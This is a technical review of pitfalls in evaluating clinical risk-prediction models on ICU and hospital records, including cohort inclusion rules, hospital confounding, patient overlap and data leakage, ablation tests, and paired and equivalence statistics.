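Krasnova and colleagues' mammography data may have a similar problem. The exams date from 2008 to 2015, and controls needed at least five years of follow-up. If outcome data ended soon after 2015, the controls would come from the early exams and the cases from all years. Their measure of whether a model ranks cancers in the order they were diagnosed uses only women with cancer, so the missing controls don't affect it. It would still be open to the shortcut, because a cancer found after a late exam would have to be diagnosed soon after that exam to be recorded.

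Short prediction horizons largely avoid the problem. When Zhan and colleagues predicted death within 90 days of discharge from the same MIMIC-IV database, their follow-up requirement excluded very few patients, including one from the lung cancer group.

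## Which patients are compared: inclusion rules, hospitals and repeated patients

Besides requiring follow-up, researchers restrict who enters a test by age, length of stay, number of visits and missing data, so two papers on the same task in the same database can test quite different patients.

### Minimum visits and minimum stays

A model that predicts a patient's next visit needs at least two visits per patient, and some researchers require more. In *Risk Horizons*, Qu and Färber (2026) tried minimums of two, three and four visits with one version of their model, which uses a patient's past visits to rank the diagnoses, procedures and drugs that a hospital might record at the next one. Recall at 10 is the share of events recorded at that next visit that are among the model's ten highest-ranked guesses.

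| Minimum visits | MIMIC-IV pairs | MIMIC-IV recall at 10 | eICU pairs | eICU recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63,168 | 0.282 | 15,214 | 0.249 |
| 3 | 42,406 | 0.289 | 7,039 | 0.290 |
| 4 | 27,452 | 0.294 | 3,697 | 0.220 |

A patient with four visits supplies three pairs, so the pair counts can be used to work out how many patients each rule removes. Raising the minimum from two visits to three removed 20,762 MIMIC-IV pairs, one for each patient with exactly two visits, who were 60% of all patients. A minimum of four leaves about 6,500 of the original 34,775 patients (19%), who supply 43% of the pairs.

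Changing the minimum number of visits raised recall on MIMIC-IV by 0.012 with the same model design. In the paper's main comparison, recall was 0.357 for the full model without its language-model step and 0.363 for RETAIN, an older recurrent network. This gap of 0.006 is half the size of the change from the visit minimum, so two papers with different minimums could easily rank the same two models in opposite orders.

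Requiring more visits per patient shrinks the training set as well as the test set. Recall can rise because frequent visitors are easier to predict, or fall because the model has fewer examples to learn from. In eICU, a minimum of four visits leaves about 920 patients. Since Qu and Färber test on a tenth of the patients, the drop to 0.220 is measured on roughly 90 people and may be mostly noise. They could have isolated the effect on the test set by scoring the model trained with a two-visit minimum only on patients with four or more visits. They kept the two-visit minimum for their main results because the stricter rules lost data without a significant gain.

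Minimum stays have a similar effect. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin and colleagues report that their 48-hour minimum excluded 34,224 of 65,366 adults with a first ICU stay in MIMIC-IV. Of those excluded, 31,292 left intensive care early and survived, while 2,920 died, either in the ICU before hour 48 or later in the same hospital stay. The rule removed about two fifths of all deaths, along with the patients who recovered fastest. Both groups are probably easy to classify, which fits the higher scores that van de Water and colleagues got with a shorter minimum stay.

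The order of the inclusion rules also affects which patients are in the cohort. Uddin and colleagues took each patient's first ICU stay and then required it to last at least 48 hours, which excludes a patient with a one-day stay in March and a five-day stay in June. If they had applied the 48-hour rule first, that patient would have entered the cohort with the June stay. The resulting cohort would have more patients who had already been in intensive care, but it would also fit the description "first ICU stays of at least 48 hours".

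*Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment* (2026) predicts unplanned returns to intensive care from MIMIC-III. It includes newborns and short stays, which some other studies exclude, so that the results apply to all the hospital's units. If newborns return at a different rate from adults, a model can raise its AUROC by distinguishing newborns from adults. A separate score for adults would show how much of the result depends on this distinction.

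Diagnosis codes are a poor inclusion rule, because a study that includes only patients with a sepsis code uses information from after discharge to select them. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which models sepsis treatment in eight hospitals, avoids this by sampling 36,930 patients from all ICU admissions, with and without sepsis. Its stated reason is that the coding scheme that defines the outcome should not also determine who is in the cohort.

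### Rebuilding published cohorts

Readers can allow for an inclusion rule only if the paper states it. In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) took 28 published studies that predicted death from MIMIC data and tried to rebuild each cohort from its written description. In half of the 38 experiments in these studies, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The largest gap in patient numbers was for a study that required adults with more than six notes and more than 100 words in them. It reported 10,202 patients, and the rebuilt cohort had 21,969. Only three of the 28 studies had published their code.

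Johnson and colleagues also trained the same two simple models, logistic regression and XGBoost, on every rebuilt cohort. In the experiments that predicted in-hospital death from a 24-hour window, XGBoost always had the same inputs, but its AUROC ranged from 0.790 on sepsis patients with no missing data to 0.907 on nearly all adults. Four studies in the review had used four different methods on the same 4,000 patients from a 2012 competition, and their AUROCs ranged only from 0.818 to 0.860.

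XGBoost did at least as well as the best published model in 82% of the comparisons, and logistic regression did so in 64%. The rebuilt cohorts differed from the original ones, though, so these figures don't show that the published models added little. One study of death within a year of discharge reported that 12.1% of its patients died, compared with 24.6% in the rebuilt cohort. Johnson and colleagues think the original researchers left out patients who died in hospital and considered this too obvious to mention. XGBoost scored 0.912 on the rebuilt cohort, compared with the published 0.853. But the rebuilt task was much easier, because the input covered the whole hospital stay and so probably included the last hours of life for patients who died in hospital.

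Researchers have since tried to solve the problem with shared code. The ICU benchmark by van de Water and colleagues builds cohorts and labels the same way across several datasets, and *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) extends it to models that first learn from unlabelled data. ACES does something similar with configuration files, which Pang and colleagues use for their 14 tasks.

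*Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), a review, lists slight differences in inclusion criteria among the main reasons why studies on MIMIC remain hard to reproduce. Two papers from 2026 use very different cohorts from MIMIC-IV. Uddin and colleagues have 31,142 patients, of whom 13.4% died in hospital. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) has 9,928, of whom 22% died in intensive care. Deaths in intensive care are only some of the deaths in hospital, so the smaller cohort must be considerably sicker. The researchers who used it took it from an earlier paper so that they could compare results, which is sensible but makes comparison with other studies harder.

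Readers can't correct for differences in test patients from the published scores alone. Researchers have to run every model on the same test patients, including older models whose scores they could have copied from the original papers.

### Patients who have notes or images

The problem also arises within a single paper when some models need data that only some patients have. *MoE-Health* (2025) combines measurements over time, chest X-rays and clinical notes. Only 37.4% of its hospital admissions have all three, and two of the models it compares were designed only for complete records.

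In an invented example, a model that predicts death from the coded record alone has an AUROC of 0.85 on 10,000 patients. A second model that also uses chest X-rays has an AUROC of 0.82 on the 4,000 patients who had one. These two scores don't show whether the X-ray helps, because they come from different groups of patients. Doctors order X-rays for patients with breathing trouble, and within that group the survivors look more like the patients who die, so predicting death is harder. If the first model scores only 0.80 on the same 4,000 patients, the X-ray adds 0.02.

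The error can also favor the image model. If the patients with X-rays include many obvious cases, such as people on ventilators, the image model can score several points higher without having learned anything from the images.

Several groups now re-run the baseline on the same subset of patients as the model it is compared with. *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026) trains one model on records alone and another on X-rays alone, using the same cohort as the combined model. The best combined model, with an AUROC of 0.833, beat both, and a difference in patients does not explain its lead. An older way of combining the two sources reached only 0.776, so the measured benefit of adding images also depends on how the network combines them with the records.

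The measured gain from adding a data type also depends on the strength of the baseline. In *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026), adding X-rays raised the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.819 in MedFuse, an older framework, but only from 0.825 to 0.835 in the new one. The new framework did better without X-rays than MedFuse did with them. Testing only MedFuse would have given a gain of 0.059, nearly six times the gain in the new framework.

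Researchers also have to decide which patients the records-only model should learn from. Training it only on patients with X-rays isolates what the images add, because both models learn from the same patients. But a hospital could train the records-only model on all its patients, and the larger training set might make up for the missing images. The best comparison therefore trains the records-only model both ways and tests each version on the patients with X-rays.

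Clinical scores are also missing for some patients. Uddin and colleagues compared their model with APACHE IVa, an established score for the risk of dying in hospital, which eICU had recorded for only 48,184 of their 54,696 patients. On those same patients, an average of five versions of their model had an AUROC of 0.825, and APACHE had 0.788. However, APACHE uses the first 24 hours in intensive care and the model uses 48, so part of the 0.037 lead may come from the extra day of data. The researchers present APACHE as a clinical reference point, not as an equal competitor.

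### Telling hospitals apart

Even when every model is tested on the same patients, a model can get a better test score by using which group a patient belongs to. Suppose a test set combines two hospitals with 1,000 patients each, and 20% of patients die at hospital A and 5% at hospital B. A model that uses only the hospital gives every patient at A a high risk score and every patient at B a low one.

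The 250 deaths and 1,750 survivors make 437,500 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. In 190,000 pairs, the patient who died was at hospital A and the survivor was at hospital B, and the model ranks them correctly because it gives patients at A the higher score. In 40,000, the hospitals were reversed, and the model ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 207,500, both patients were at the same hospital and have the same score, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is (190,000 + 103,750) / 437,500 = 0.67. Within each hospital it is 0.5, because every patient there has the same score.

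The pooled AUROC is always a weighted average of the two kinds of comparison:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs in which both patients come from the same hospital, 47% in the example. It shrinks quickly as hospitals are added. If eICU's 205 hospitals all had the same size and death rate, fewer than 1% of pairs would come from a single hospital. The real hospitals differ in size, which raises the share, but a pooled eICU score still depends mainly on comparisons between patients in different hospitals, which a doctor deciding whom to see first on a ward never makes.

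Pooling patients from different hospitals can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model ignores the hospital and has an AUROC of 0.70, both within each hospital and on the pooled patients. Another ranks every patient at hospital A above every patient at hospital B and has an AUROC of 0.65 within each hospital. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one patient who had the outcome and one who didn't, that a model ranks correctly. Of the 437,500 pairs in the pooled data, 207,500 are within one hospital, and the second model ranks 65% of these correctly. It also ranks correctly all 190,000 pairs in which the patient with the outcome was at hospital A and the other was at hospital B. Its pooled AUROC is therefore (207,500 × 0.65 + 190,000) / 437,500 = 0.74, which is higher than the first model's, although it is worse at both hospitals.

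A model can identify a patient's hospital without a column that names it. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, summarises the best-known case, a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their model could identify the hospital system that had produced an image, and differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals then confounded its predictions. Coded records contain similar clues, such as which tests a hospital orders routinely and how often staff record blood pressure.

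The simplest check is to report the AUROC for each hospital. LeakBench does this, and its worst hospital scored 0.06 below the pooled AUROC. But scores for single hospitals can be very noisy. The average hospital in Uddin and colleagues' eICU cohort has 267 patients, of whom about 32 died. With so few deaths, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.1. An average over hospitals, weighted by each one's number of pairs, is much steadier. This is the same calculation as the one for patients with similar event counts, but with hospitals as the groups.

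Per-hospital scores measure how well a model ranks patients at hospitals it has learned from, not at new ones. Hendel measured this difference on 40,336 ICU stays from two US hospital systems, using models that predicted whether sepsis would start within 12 hours. Both versions of the model were tested on the same patients, none of whom were in the training data. One version's training data included other patients from the test hospital, while the other version learned only from the other hospital. Including the test hospital's patients raised the AUROC by 0.054 to 0.080, depending on how Hendel filled in missing measurements. The gap might be smaller with training data from many hospitals, since the second version had only one outside source to learn from.

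The gain of 0.054 to 0.080 holds for a hospital that trains its own model but disappears for one that buys a model, so the data split should match the model's intended use. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* reserved 10,909 eICU patients for adapting its models and 43,878 for testing. No patient is in both groups, but a hospital can have patients in both, so the results after adaptation apply to a hospital that can supply some data of its own.

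Risk differs by hour of stay and pattern of care as well as by hospital. In Hendel's data, a model given only the time a patient had spent in intensive care predicted sepsis with an AUROC of 0.728. Adding how often staff had taken each measurement in the past six hours raised it to 0.761, and adding the measured values raised it only to 0.779. Hour of stay alone also predicted sepsis within each hospital system (0.730 and 0.771), so per-hospital scores would not have exposed a model's reliance on it here. The event-count baseline for sepsis should therefore also include hour of stay.

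### The same patient in training and test data

The smallest group is a single patient. If some of a patient's records are in the training data and others are in the test data, a model can learn to recognise the patient and repeat the label it learned for them. Chaibub Neto and colleagues (2019), among others, documented this failure, and Hendel has measured how much data preparation affects it.

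Hendel first tested how recognisable patients are. A classifier was given one hour of a patient's ICU record, paired with either a later hour from the same patient or the same later hour from another patient, and had to distinguish the two kinds of pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The classifier reached 0.916 using the recorded measurements plus counts of how often staff took them, and 0.879 using the counts alone.

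ICU records have many gaps because staff take some blood tests only once a day. A common remedy is to carry the last value forward until the next one arrives. This raised the classifier's AUROC to 0.993, because a sodium result from 6 am then appears in every hour of the day with the same potassium and creatinine results, and together they almost identify the patient.

Matching the pairs by hospital reduced these figures only slightly, to 0.989 with values carried forward and 0.879 without, so the classifier was not just recognising the hospital. A stricter version drew the second patient from the five most similar patients available. The AUROC was then 0.977 with values carried forward, but fell to 0.790 without and to 0.685 for the counts alone. Much of the signal in the counts therefore comes from the type of patient.

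Hendel then trained sepsis models in two ways, using the same number of training examples, and scored both on the same patient-hours. In one, about half of each test patient's hours could be in the training data, and in the other, none were. The table gives the AUROCs for five ways of handling missing values.

| Missing values | Patients shared with training | Patients held out |
|---|---|---|
| Last value carried forward without limit | 0.887 | 0.740 |
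| Last value carried forward for up to six hours | 0.816 | 0.706 |
| Estimated by a regression | 0.808 | 0.734 |
| Left blank | 0.724 | 0.694 |
| Replaced by the average | 0.725 | 0.693 |

Sharing patients inflated every score, but by very different amounts. Carrying values forward without limit seems to improve on blanks by 0.163 when patients are shared, and by only 0.046 when they are not. The improvement is real, but more than two thirds of its apparent size comes from the split. The ranking also changes. Carrying values forward for six hours is slightly better than the regression when patients are shared and clearly worse when they are not, so a researcher who split the data by hour would choose the wrong method.

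The pattern was the same on a second dataset of 12,000 ICU stays with death in hospital as the outcome. Carrying values forward was better than blanks by 0.150 with shared patients and by 0.068 with held-out patients. Hendel points out that one of the hospitals in the first dataset also supplied the second.

Splitting by patient removes the problem for a study's own training data, and most of the studies above do it. Uddin and colleagues go further and use one stay per patient. But two kinds of overlap can survive the split. One is between datasets. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital and cover some of the same years, so a model trained on one and tested on the other may be tested on patients it was trained on. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* trains on MIMIC-III and uses only MIMIC-IV stays from 2013 or later, after MIMIC-III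 ends. This prevents the same stay from appearing twice, but a patient treated in both periods could still be in both datasets.

Pretraining can also expose a model to patients who later appear in the test set. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) classifies chest X-rays using RAD-DINO, an image model that another group had pretrained. RAD-DINO's training data included 96.6% of the study's X-rays, without their labels. Splitting the patients afterwards can't undo that exposure, and the researchers could not tell how much it improved the results because they had no comparable model trained without those patients.

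The same study also recommends reporting how many patients, rather than images, have the outcome in each part of the data. If a test set's forty positive X-rays come from four patients, the score depends on four people. It further recommends a lookup baseline that involves no learning. With repeated patients, for example, the baseline could repeat the label from the patient's previous record. Qu and Färber use a baseline of this kind, which predicts that the next visit will repeat the last one. Its recall at 10 was 0.269, about three quarters of the 0.357 that their model achieved without a language model.

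A clinic that follows the same people for years may legitimately want a model that has learned from their earlier visits, provided training uses only what the clinic knew before each prediction. Hendel tested this too, by letting the model learn from a test patient's earlier hours only if it was already known whether sepsis had followed within 12 hours. The advantage disappeared, and the AUROC with values carried forward was 0.007 lower than with the patients held out. This is limited reassurance, because all of those earlier hours were labelled "no sepsis" and gave the model no positive examples to remember. For a condition that comes and goes, such as asthma attacks, earlier labels could legitimately help a great deal.

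Splitting records by date does not replace splitting them by patient, because the same patient can have records on both sides of the cut. Hendel found this problem in data on hard drives and mortgages. After a cut at a fixed date, 95% of the drives and 75% of the loans had records on both sides, and measured performance was still inflated. The same overlap occurs with people with chronic illnesses who return to the same hospital every year. If the model is meant for new patients, researchers need to remove anyone from the test period who was also in the training data.

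### Matched test sets and what they remove

Per-hospital scores become impractical when researchers need to check several variables at once, such as hospital, scanner, ward and hour of stay. They can then build a matched test set by pairing each patient who has the outcome with one who doesn't but has the same values of those variables. The variables no longer differ between the two groups, so no model can use them to tell the groups apart.

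In the two-hospital example, the researchers would keep all 250 patients who died and choose 200 survivors from hospital A and 50 from hospital B. Hospital A then supplies 80% of both groups, and the model that uses only the hospital scores 0.5 on the pooled set. A model that still scores well must be using something other than the hospital. The researchers should run every model on the same matched set, because matching changes some models' scores more than others. The model that sorted patients by hospital first would now score below the one that ignored the hospital.

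Matching can easily remove differences that a model should use. Suppose 15% of patients over 70 and 5% of younger patients die, with 1,000 patients in each group. A model that uses only whether a patient is over 70 has an AUROC of 0.64. After matching on age, its AUROC is 0.5, although age is a risk factor that hospitals would want the model to use. A matched score therefore understates what a model can do in practice, sometimes by a lot. The case-control dementia model that Reps and colleagues rebuilt had the same problem in training.

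Matching on variables that the illness changes is even riskier. If researchers match on the number of blood tests to remove the effect of staff routines, they compare patients who died with survivors who also had many tests, most of whom were very ill. The model must then distinguish patients who died from very ill patients who survived. A low score would not prove that the model had relied on staff routines before, because the matching also removed much of the real difference in illness.

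Even the hospital can be a legitimate predictor. If Hospital A has a higher death rate because ambulances take the worst cases there, a patient at A really is at higher risk. A regional health service deciding how to share a few specialist beds between the two hospitals would want the model to account for this, and the pooled AUROC of 0.67 is a fair measure for that decision. The same model is useless to a doctor at either hospital. Its performance at a third hospital depends on whether the clue it uses still indicates sicker patients there or only a different scanner.

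The matched set has 500 patients, half of whom died, compared with 12.5% of the original 2,000. This higher death rate shifts the AUPRC and the predicted risks, as in case-control studies. Researchers should therefore report the matched AUROC next to the unmatched one, list the variables they matched on, and measure calibration and AUPRC only on all 2,000 original patients.

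## Choosing a check and reading its result

Few research groups have time to run every check on every model, and readers usually have only the paper. The methods section often shows which problem is most likely, which is a good guide to which check to run first. The effort estimates in the table assume that the researchers still have their data and code.

| What the paper describes | Check to run | Cost |
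|---|---|---|
| Models with different context windows or numbers of tokens per event | Matched-history re-run | One new training run per model, more if pretraining is included |
| Retrieved passages or summaries as input | The most recent notes, cut to the same token budget | New predictions only |
| Models scored on different patients | Every model on one shared cohort | New predictions, or retraining if the inclusion rules change |
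| Long records, or many tests and visits | Event-count baseline, and AUROC among patients with similar counts | One small model |
| A window counted back from diagnosis, death or discharge | Re-anchored prediction time | A new cohort, and retraining of every model |
| Input from the whole stay, or diagnosis codes from the same stay | Refit without the late variables | New input data and retraining |
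| Risk scores that continue after treatment begins | Scores from before the first treatment order | Rescoring, if the data include order times |
| Recent records and a long prediction horizon | Date-only benchmark, then a restricted cohort or longer follow-up | Almost nothing for the benchmark, then retraining and either fewer patients or years of waiting |
| Patients from several hospitals pooled | AUROC within each hospital | Rescoring |
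| Records split by admission, hour or image | Split by patient | Retraining |

Researchers who saved each test patient's score, outcome, hospital and record date can do the rescoring in an afternoon. It makes sense to do it first, because the result can make slower checks unnecessary. For example, if the date-only benchmark is close to 0.5, there is usually little reason to discard recent patients.

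When a paper has several of these problems, researchers should fix the patients, labels and prediction times before matching the events each model receives, because they would have to repeat a matched-history re-run done on the wrong cohort.

### What each result can prove

A sufficiency test, such as the event-count baseline or the date-only benchmark, measures how well the suspected signal alone predicts the outcome. A high score shows that the signal is enough to reach that score, but a full model might reach it in another way. Yang and colleagues describe a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and records of what the care team did, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models came close to published scores for models with the full record. The published scores probably came from other patients, so the size of the remaining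 gap is uncertain.

A reliance test removes the signal from the test records and scores an already trained model on them. If the score drops, the model was using the signal. Zeng and colleagues' truncation experiment was a reliance test, because the language model's weights never changed. The drop can overstate the model's reliance if the altered records look unlike the training data. Swapping in values from another patient keeps each value realistic but can create impossible combinations, such as a pregnancy test in an elderly man. The drop can also understate reliance. If a diagnosis and a drug give the same information, removing either one may change the score little, even though the model uses both.

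A retraining test removes the signal from both the training and the test data. It shows whether a model can reach the score without the signal, perhaps by using something correlated with it.

Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.86, and a model using only event counts has 0.78. Scrambling the event counts in the test records lowers the first model's AUROC to 0.79, while retraining it without them gives 0.855. The original model relies heavily on the counts, but a model can do almost as well without them. The retrained version is the better choice for a hospital that expects its testing routines to change, because its AUROC is only 0.005 lower today and it should be less sensitive to the change.

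Yang and colleagues warn that neither a ranking of important variables nor a single ablation can show how much clinicians' judgement contributed to a score. A worried doctor may order a lactate test and also ask nurses to measure blood pressure more often. An ablation that removes the orders leaves the extra blood pressure measurements in the record.

### Replacing the history with zeros

*Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example of a retraining test. Its model, EHRFlow, starts from the latest day in a patient's record and forecasts which clinical code the record will contain at times from 90 days to three years ahead. A separate network condenses the last 32 recorded days into 32 numbers, which the forecasting network receives as extra input. The score is the share of forecasts in which the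 true code is among the model's top five.

Adding the history also makes the forecasting network slightly larger, and a larger network might score better for that reason alone. The researchers tested this in two ways. First, they narrowed the network's hidden layers from 488 units to 481, so that it had as many parameters as the version without history. Second, they kept the full size but set the 32 numbers to zero in both training and testing. The table gives the average over six simulated datasets, followed by the individual results for two of them.

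| Version | Six datasets | Chemotherapy | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.897 | 0.865 | 0.775 |
| Parameter count matched | 0.897 | 0.858 | 0.784 |
| History replaced by zeros | 0.869 | 0.783 | 0.766 |
| No history input | 0.869 | 0.785 | 0.767 |

Matching the parameter count left the average unchanged, while replacing the history with zeros lowered it to the score of the model with no history. The gain of 0.028 therefore comes from the contents of the history, not from the larger network. In the chemotherapy simulation, patients get permanently worse after 180 days of total drug exposure, which can't be determined from the latest day alone. The gain there was 0.080, and accuracy rose with the number of past days in the input before levelling off.

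The heart failure simulation works as a control because a patient's next state depends only on the current one, so history should add little. It added 0.008 in one version of EHRFlow and 0.017 in another, which draws its training paths differently. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues suggest that past records help the model estimate a current state that the latest record shows only partly. Some of the gain may also be noise. Removing seven of the 488 units raised the heart failure score by 0.009 in one version and lowered it by 0.015 in the other, and removing so few units is unlikely to have a real effect that large.

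Even with the zeros, the version "without history" still receives some information about the length and pace of the record, because the input for the latest day includes the time since the patient registered, the time since the main diagnosis and the days since the previous event.

The researchers ran these ablations only on simulated patients. On real records, they compared the full model with the version without history input. History raised accuracy from 0.548 to 0.621 for heart failure patients in UK primary care and from 0.279 to 0.302 for Stanford patients. The simulations make it unlikely that network size explains these gains, but a run with zeros on the real data would have tested this directly. None of the experiments blanked the history of a trained model, so they don't show how well EHRFlow would perform in a clinic that had only a patient's latest record.

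### Pairing patients and repeating runs

Two models tested on the same patients tend to make the same mistakes, so the difference between their scores is much less uncertain than either score. If the two scores have standard errors $\text{SE}_A$ and $\text{SE}_B$ and a correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

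If researchers test two models on the same patients, and the models' scores each have a standard error of 0.014 and a correlation of 0.96, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 0.004. If they tested the models on different patients, the correlation would be zero and the standard error of the difference would be 0.020, five times as large.

The bootstrap is a simple way to get the paired figure. Researchers draw patients from the test set at random, with replacement, to form a set of the same size. They score both models on it, record the difference, and repeat this a few thousand times. If a patient has many predictions, all of them must enter or leave the sample together. Yang and colleagues ask for intervals that allow for this. A model that updates every 20 minutes makes 72 predictions a day for each patient, and treating those predictions as if they came from 72 patients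 would make the interval far too narrow.

The bootstrap measures only the variation due to which patients are in the test set. Training also involves chance, because the network starts from random weights and is trained on examples in random order. Researchers therefore train each model several times with different random seeds. The spread across seeds does not measure how the result would change with other patients, so a careful comparison needs both the bootstrap and several seeds.

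Five seeds are common, and Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues used five for their ablations, but five pairs can provide only limited evidence on their own. The sign-flip test they used for their main comparisons assumes that, if two models are equally good, each paired difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Five differences have 32 possible patterns of signs, so even if the new model does better with all five seeds, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

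Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues got much smaller p-values by combining the differences from several datasets and testing only for an improvement. Combining datasets is reasonable, but it can hide a weak result in one of them. At Stanford, one version of EHRFlow gained only 0.008 from history, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.013 across runs. A significant combined result doesn't settle whether history helped that version there.

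### Showing that two models are equivalent

A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one, especially in a small study. The only reported result of the matched-token test of FiLM is a p-value above 0.05.

To show that two models perform equally well, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that they would consider unimportant. If $\hat d$ is the measured difference, the models are equivalent when

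$$\hat d - 1.645\,\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} > -\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \hat d + 1.645\,\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} < \delta$$

This means the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure is two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

The table shows three invented comparisons between a model given the full history and the same model given matched history. The margin is 0.010 in AUROC.

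| Test patients | Difference | Standard error | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both models | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.62 | −0.005 to 0.009 | Equivalent |
| Different for each model | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.92 | −0.031 to 0.035 | Undecided |
| The same, and ten times as many | 0.004 | 0.0013 | 0.002 | 0.002 to 0.006 | Equivalent |

The second comparison has the highest p-value but is the weakest evidence that the models are equal, because the true difference could be 0.03 in either direction. The third difference is statistically significant but too small to matter by the researchers' own standard.

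Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin before they see the results, and it should depend on the question. If a new model leads by 0.020 and they want to know whether extra history explains the lead, passing with a margin of 0.010 lets them conclude that history explains less than half of it. The same margin would be useless for a lead of 0.004. The margin also determines how large the study must be. Two equal models have at least an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.010 only if the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.0034 or less.

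### Controls with a known answer

On a real clinical task, nobody knows the highest AUROC that any model could reach, so 0.80 might be close to that limit or far below it. Montgomery and colleagues avoided this problem in *How Should Transformers Encode Numeric Values in Electronic Health Records?* by inserting one synthetic laboratory value into each real patient record. The value came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean that depended on the label. Nothing else in the record was related to the label.

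For two normal distributions with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{opt}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_0|}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Means of 35 and 65 give 0.98, means of 45 and 55 give 0.76, and means of 48 and 52 give 0.61. Montgomery and colleagues then scored each model by its information efficiency, the share of the available signal that it recovered:

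$$\text{info}_{\text{eff}} = \max\!\left(\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{model}}-0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{opt}}-0.5},\,0\right)$$

A model with an AUROC of 0.58 on the hardest version has an efficiency of 0.72. On the middle version, a model needs an AUROC of 0.69 to reach the same efficiency. The second model would look much better if we compared only the raw AUROCs.

Efficiency is a noisy measure when the signal is weak. The smallest experiment had 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them in the test set. With a best AUROC of 0.61, the standard error is about 0.018 in measured AUROC, or 0.16 in efficiency. The researchers ran each experiment five times, which reduces the noise. But the formula sets negative values to zero, so a model that only guesses would still average an efficiency of about 0.07.

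Montgomery and colleagues placed the label 10 to 180 days after the last synthetic value, so the control tests how well a model uses numbers. Researchers could also test how far back in the record a model can use them by placing the value 100, 1,000 or 5,000 events before the prediction time and seeing where the efficiency falls to zero.

The checks also need controls. A positive control contains the fault that the check should find, and a negative control does not. Bao and colleagues ran their leakage check on modelling pipelines with known faults and on clean ones. Refitting the clean pipelines left their AUPRC unchanged, as it should. Another of their controls used only admission data and ranked patients reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its alert threshold was so aggressive that the model was harmful at some decision thresholds. It passed the leakage check but failed the calibration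 and net benefit checks. The simulation with a real rise in risk over time similarly tested whether the date-shortcut remedies preserved a true trend.

### What the guidelines ask for

Two sets of guidelines cover clinical prediction models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that authors should report. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for readers and reviewers to judge a study's quality and risk of bias. The table compares the parts most relevant here.

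| Topic | TRIPOD+AI: what authors report | PROBAST+AI: what reviewers judge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Eligibility criteria, centres, and the number of people with and without the outcome | Whether the inclusion rules give a representative dataset |
| Dates | Start and end of recruitment, and end of follow-up | Whether the analysis handles censored patients properly |
| Inputs | How and when each was measured | Whether each would be available when the model is used |
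| Outcome | Definition and time horizon | Whether the interval between inputs and outcome is appropriate |
| Training and test data | Differences in setting, eligibility, inputs and outcome | Whether there is evidence that the study avoided leakage |
| Several models | Measures used to compare them | No specific question |

Collins and colleagues state that their list does not prescribe how to build or evaluate a model. A study that counts its windows back from the diagnosis can therefore satisfy every item by describing those windows clearly. Under the stricter questions from Moons and colleagues, a reviewer can object to the study design or to inputs that would not be available in time.

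Neither list includes an item on how many events each model received, how long its context window was or how many records the researchers truncated, so a comparison of models given very unequal patient histories could satisfy both. Neither includes an event-count or date-only baseline.

The word "leakage" can also cause confusion. Moons and colleagues define it as development data ending up in the evaluation, so a diagnosis code added after discharge falls under their separate question about availability. A paper can therefore report that it avoided leakage in their sense and still use such codes. An antibiotic order placed an hour before the prediction would be acceptable under both questions, although it may reveal that the doctor already suspects sepsis.

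TRIPOD+AI's item on when inputs were measured also doesn't cover when they became available, and a laboratory may report a result hours after the blood sample is taken. Ramadan and colleagues, who followed TRIPOD+AI in their own study, recommend that papers add a short statement in which researchers name the source of each type of variable and explain why they believe it was available by the prediction time.

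### How often studies run these checks

Reviews mostly count faults rather than checks, as Ramadan and colleagues did for diagnosis codes. The review *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) gave its maximum leakage score to seven studies, which used both measurements that define the disease, such as creatinine, and close proxies for them.

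The kidney review also includes an experiment that adds leakage in steps. Without leakage, accuracy was between 92.5% and 97.5%, depending on the model, and it rose as leakage increased. Proxies alone added five percentage points for AdaBoost, the weakest model. The strongest model had little room to improve, so the size of the gain partly reflects the model's initial accuracy. The review found no inputs from after the prediction time, but most of the datasets recorded each patient only once, which makes that kind of leak impossible to detect in them.

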